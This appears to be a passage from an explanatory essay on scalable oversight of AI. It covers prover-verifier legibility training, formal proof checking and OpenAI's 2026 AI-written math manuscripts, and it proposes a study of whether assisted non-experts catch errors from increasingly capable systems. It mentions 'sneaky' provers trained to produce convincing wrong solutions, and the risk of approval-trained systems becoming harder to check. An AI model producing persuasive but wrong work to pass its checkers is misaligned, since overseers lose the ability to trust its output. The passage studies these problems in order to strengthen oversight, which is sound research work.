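The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. Over successive rounds of the checkability training, people judged the solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as those from before the training, and more of them were correct.

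The checkable model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. In a pilot study that the researchers consider potentially flawed, people also found it harder to judge the sneaky solutions from later rounds.

The size of the gap between prover and verifier mattered here too. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced solutions that were hard to follow, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't work well either. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed this, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak.

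In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) removed the legibility tax in a small experiment by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check, without changing the answer. The solver's solutions were correct 57.0% of the time and the rewritten ones 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

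The people in the 2024 experiment had enough mathematical skill but too little time, and the training relied on known answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that researchers mostly use verification as a training method or assume the checker is accurate. We can't assume this of non-experts, because their accuracy as checkers is what is in question.

### When a computer can check the proof

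Mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a statement and its proof in a precise language, and a program checks whether every step follows. Unless the program has a bug, the result is equally reliable whether a professor or an untrusted AI wrote the proof, and the person running the check doesn't need to understand it.

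However, the check covers only the statement as written. Suppose you ask an AI to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. The correct formal statement is that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. Without the condition that p + 2 is prime, it means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved over 2,000 years ago. A proof of that weaker statement would pass the check without showing that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two.

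Anyone who knows what a prime is can spot that omission, but a statement in research mathematics may depend on dozens of definitions that only specialists understand. With a formal proof, an expert has much less to read but still has to read the statement.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative said that about half of the results were published without full verification.

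Problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. When IBTimes Australia published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, mathematicians had not confirmed the main claims, and the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them.

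Machine checking can be fast. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's statement that its model took 88 hours to find the solution it proposed to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and another 17 to formalise and verify it. People have to check results that have no formal version, and there are hundreds of manuscripts to read. Mathematicians also doubt whether the AI's solutions are clear enough for others to understand and build on, according to Mint.

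A formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important. And most work people need to oversee, such as health advice or a business plan, has no formal statement to check.

### A test with a widening gap

Sandwiching loses its answer key when experts are no longer better than the AI, but formal proofs could still supply one. Researchers would collect AI-written arguments, in ordinary prose, for mathematical claims. Half of the claims would have formal proofs that they are true, and the other half would have formal proofs that they are false. Specialists would only confirm that each formal statement matches the claim.

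The judges would be mathematics graduates working outside their own field. They would see the prose argument but not the formal version, and would use a tool such as a critique or debate to decide whether to accept the claim. Specialists would judge the same arguments without the tool.

The researchers would use four AI systems of increasing ability, the strongest better at these problems than any specialist. Each system would have two versions, one also trained on the judges' earlier approvals. The researchers would test the three weaker systems, publish a forecast of the error-catch rate for the strongest one, and then test that system.

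To detect a fall in the error-catch rate from 60% to 45%, researchers would need about 170 independent verdicts on false claims for each version. If each person judges ten false claims and their answers are moderately correlated (ρ = 0.1), the study needs about 33 people per version, or roughly 260 for all eight. Researchers should then repeat the study on a task with no formal proofs, such as judging an AI's predictions about laboratory experiments run only after the verdicts are in.

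If the error-catch rate held steady and the forecast for the strongest system proved correct on both tasks, there would be some reason to trust the method with a slightly stronger system. If the rate fell steadily as the systems improved, then even if assisted non-experts matched today's experts, that would be little evidence that they could oversee stronger systems. If the rate fell only for the versions trained on approval, the tool would be safe for checking finished work but not for training.
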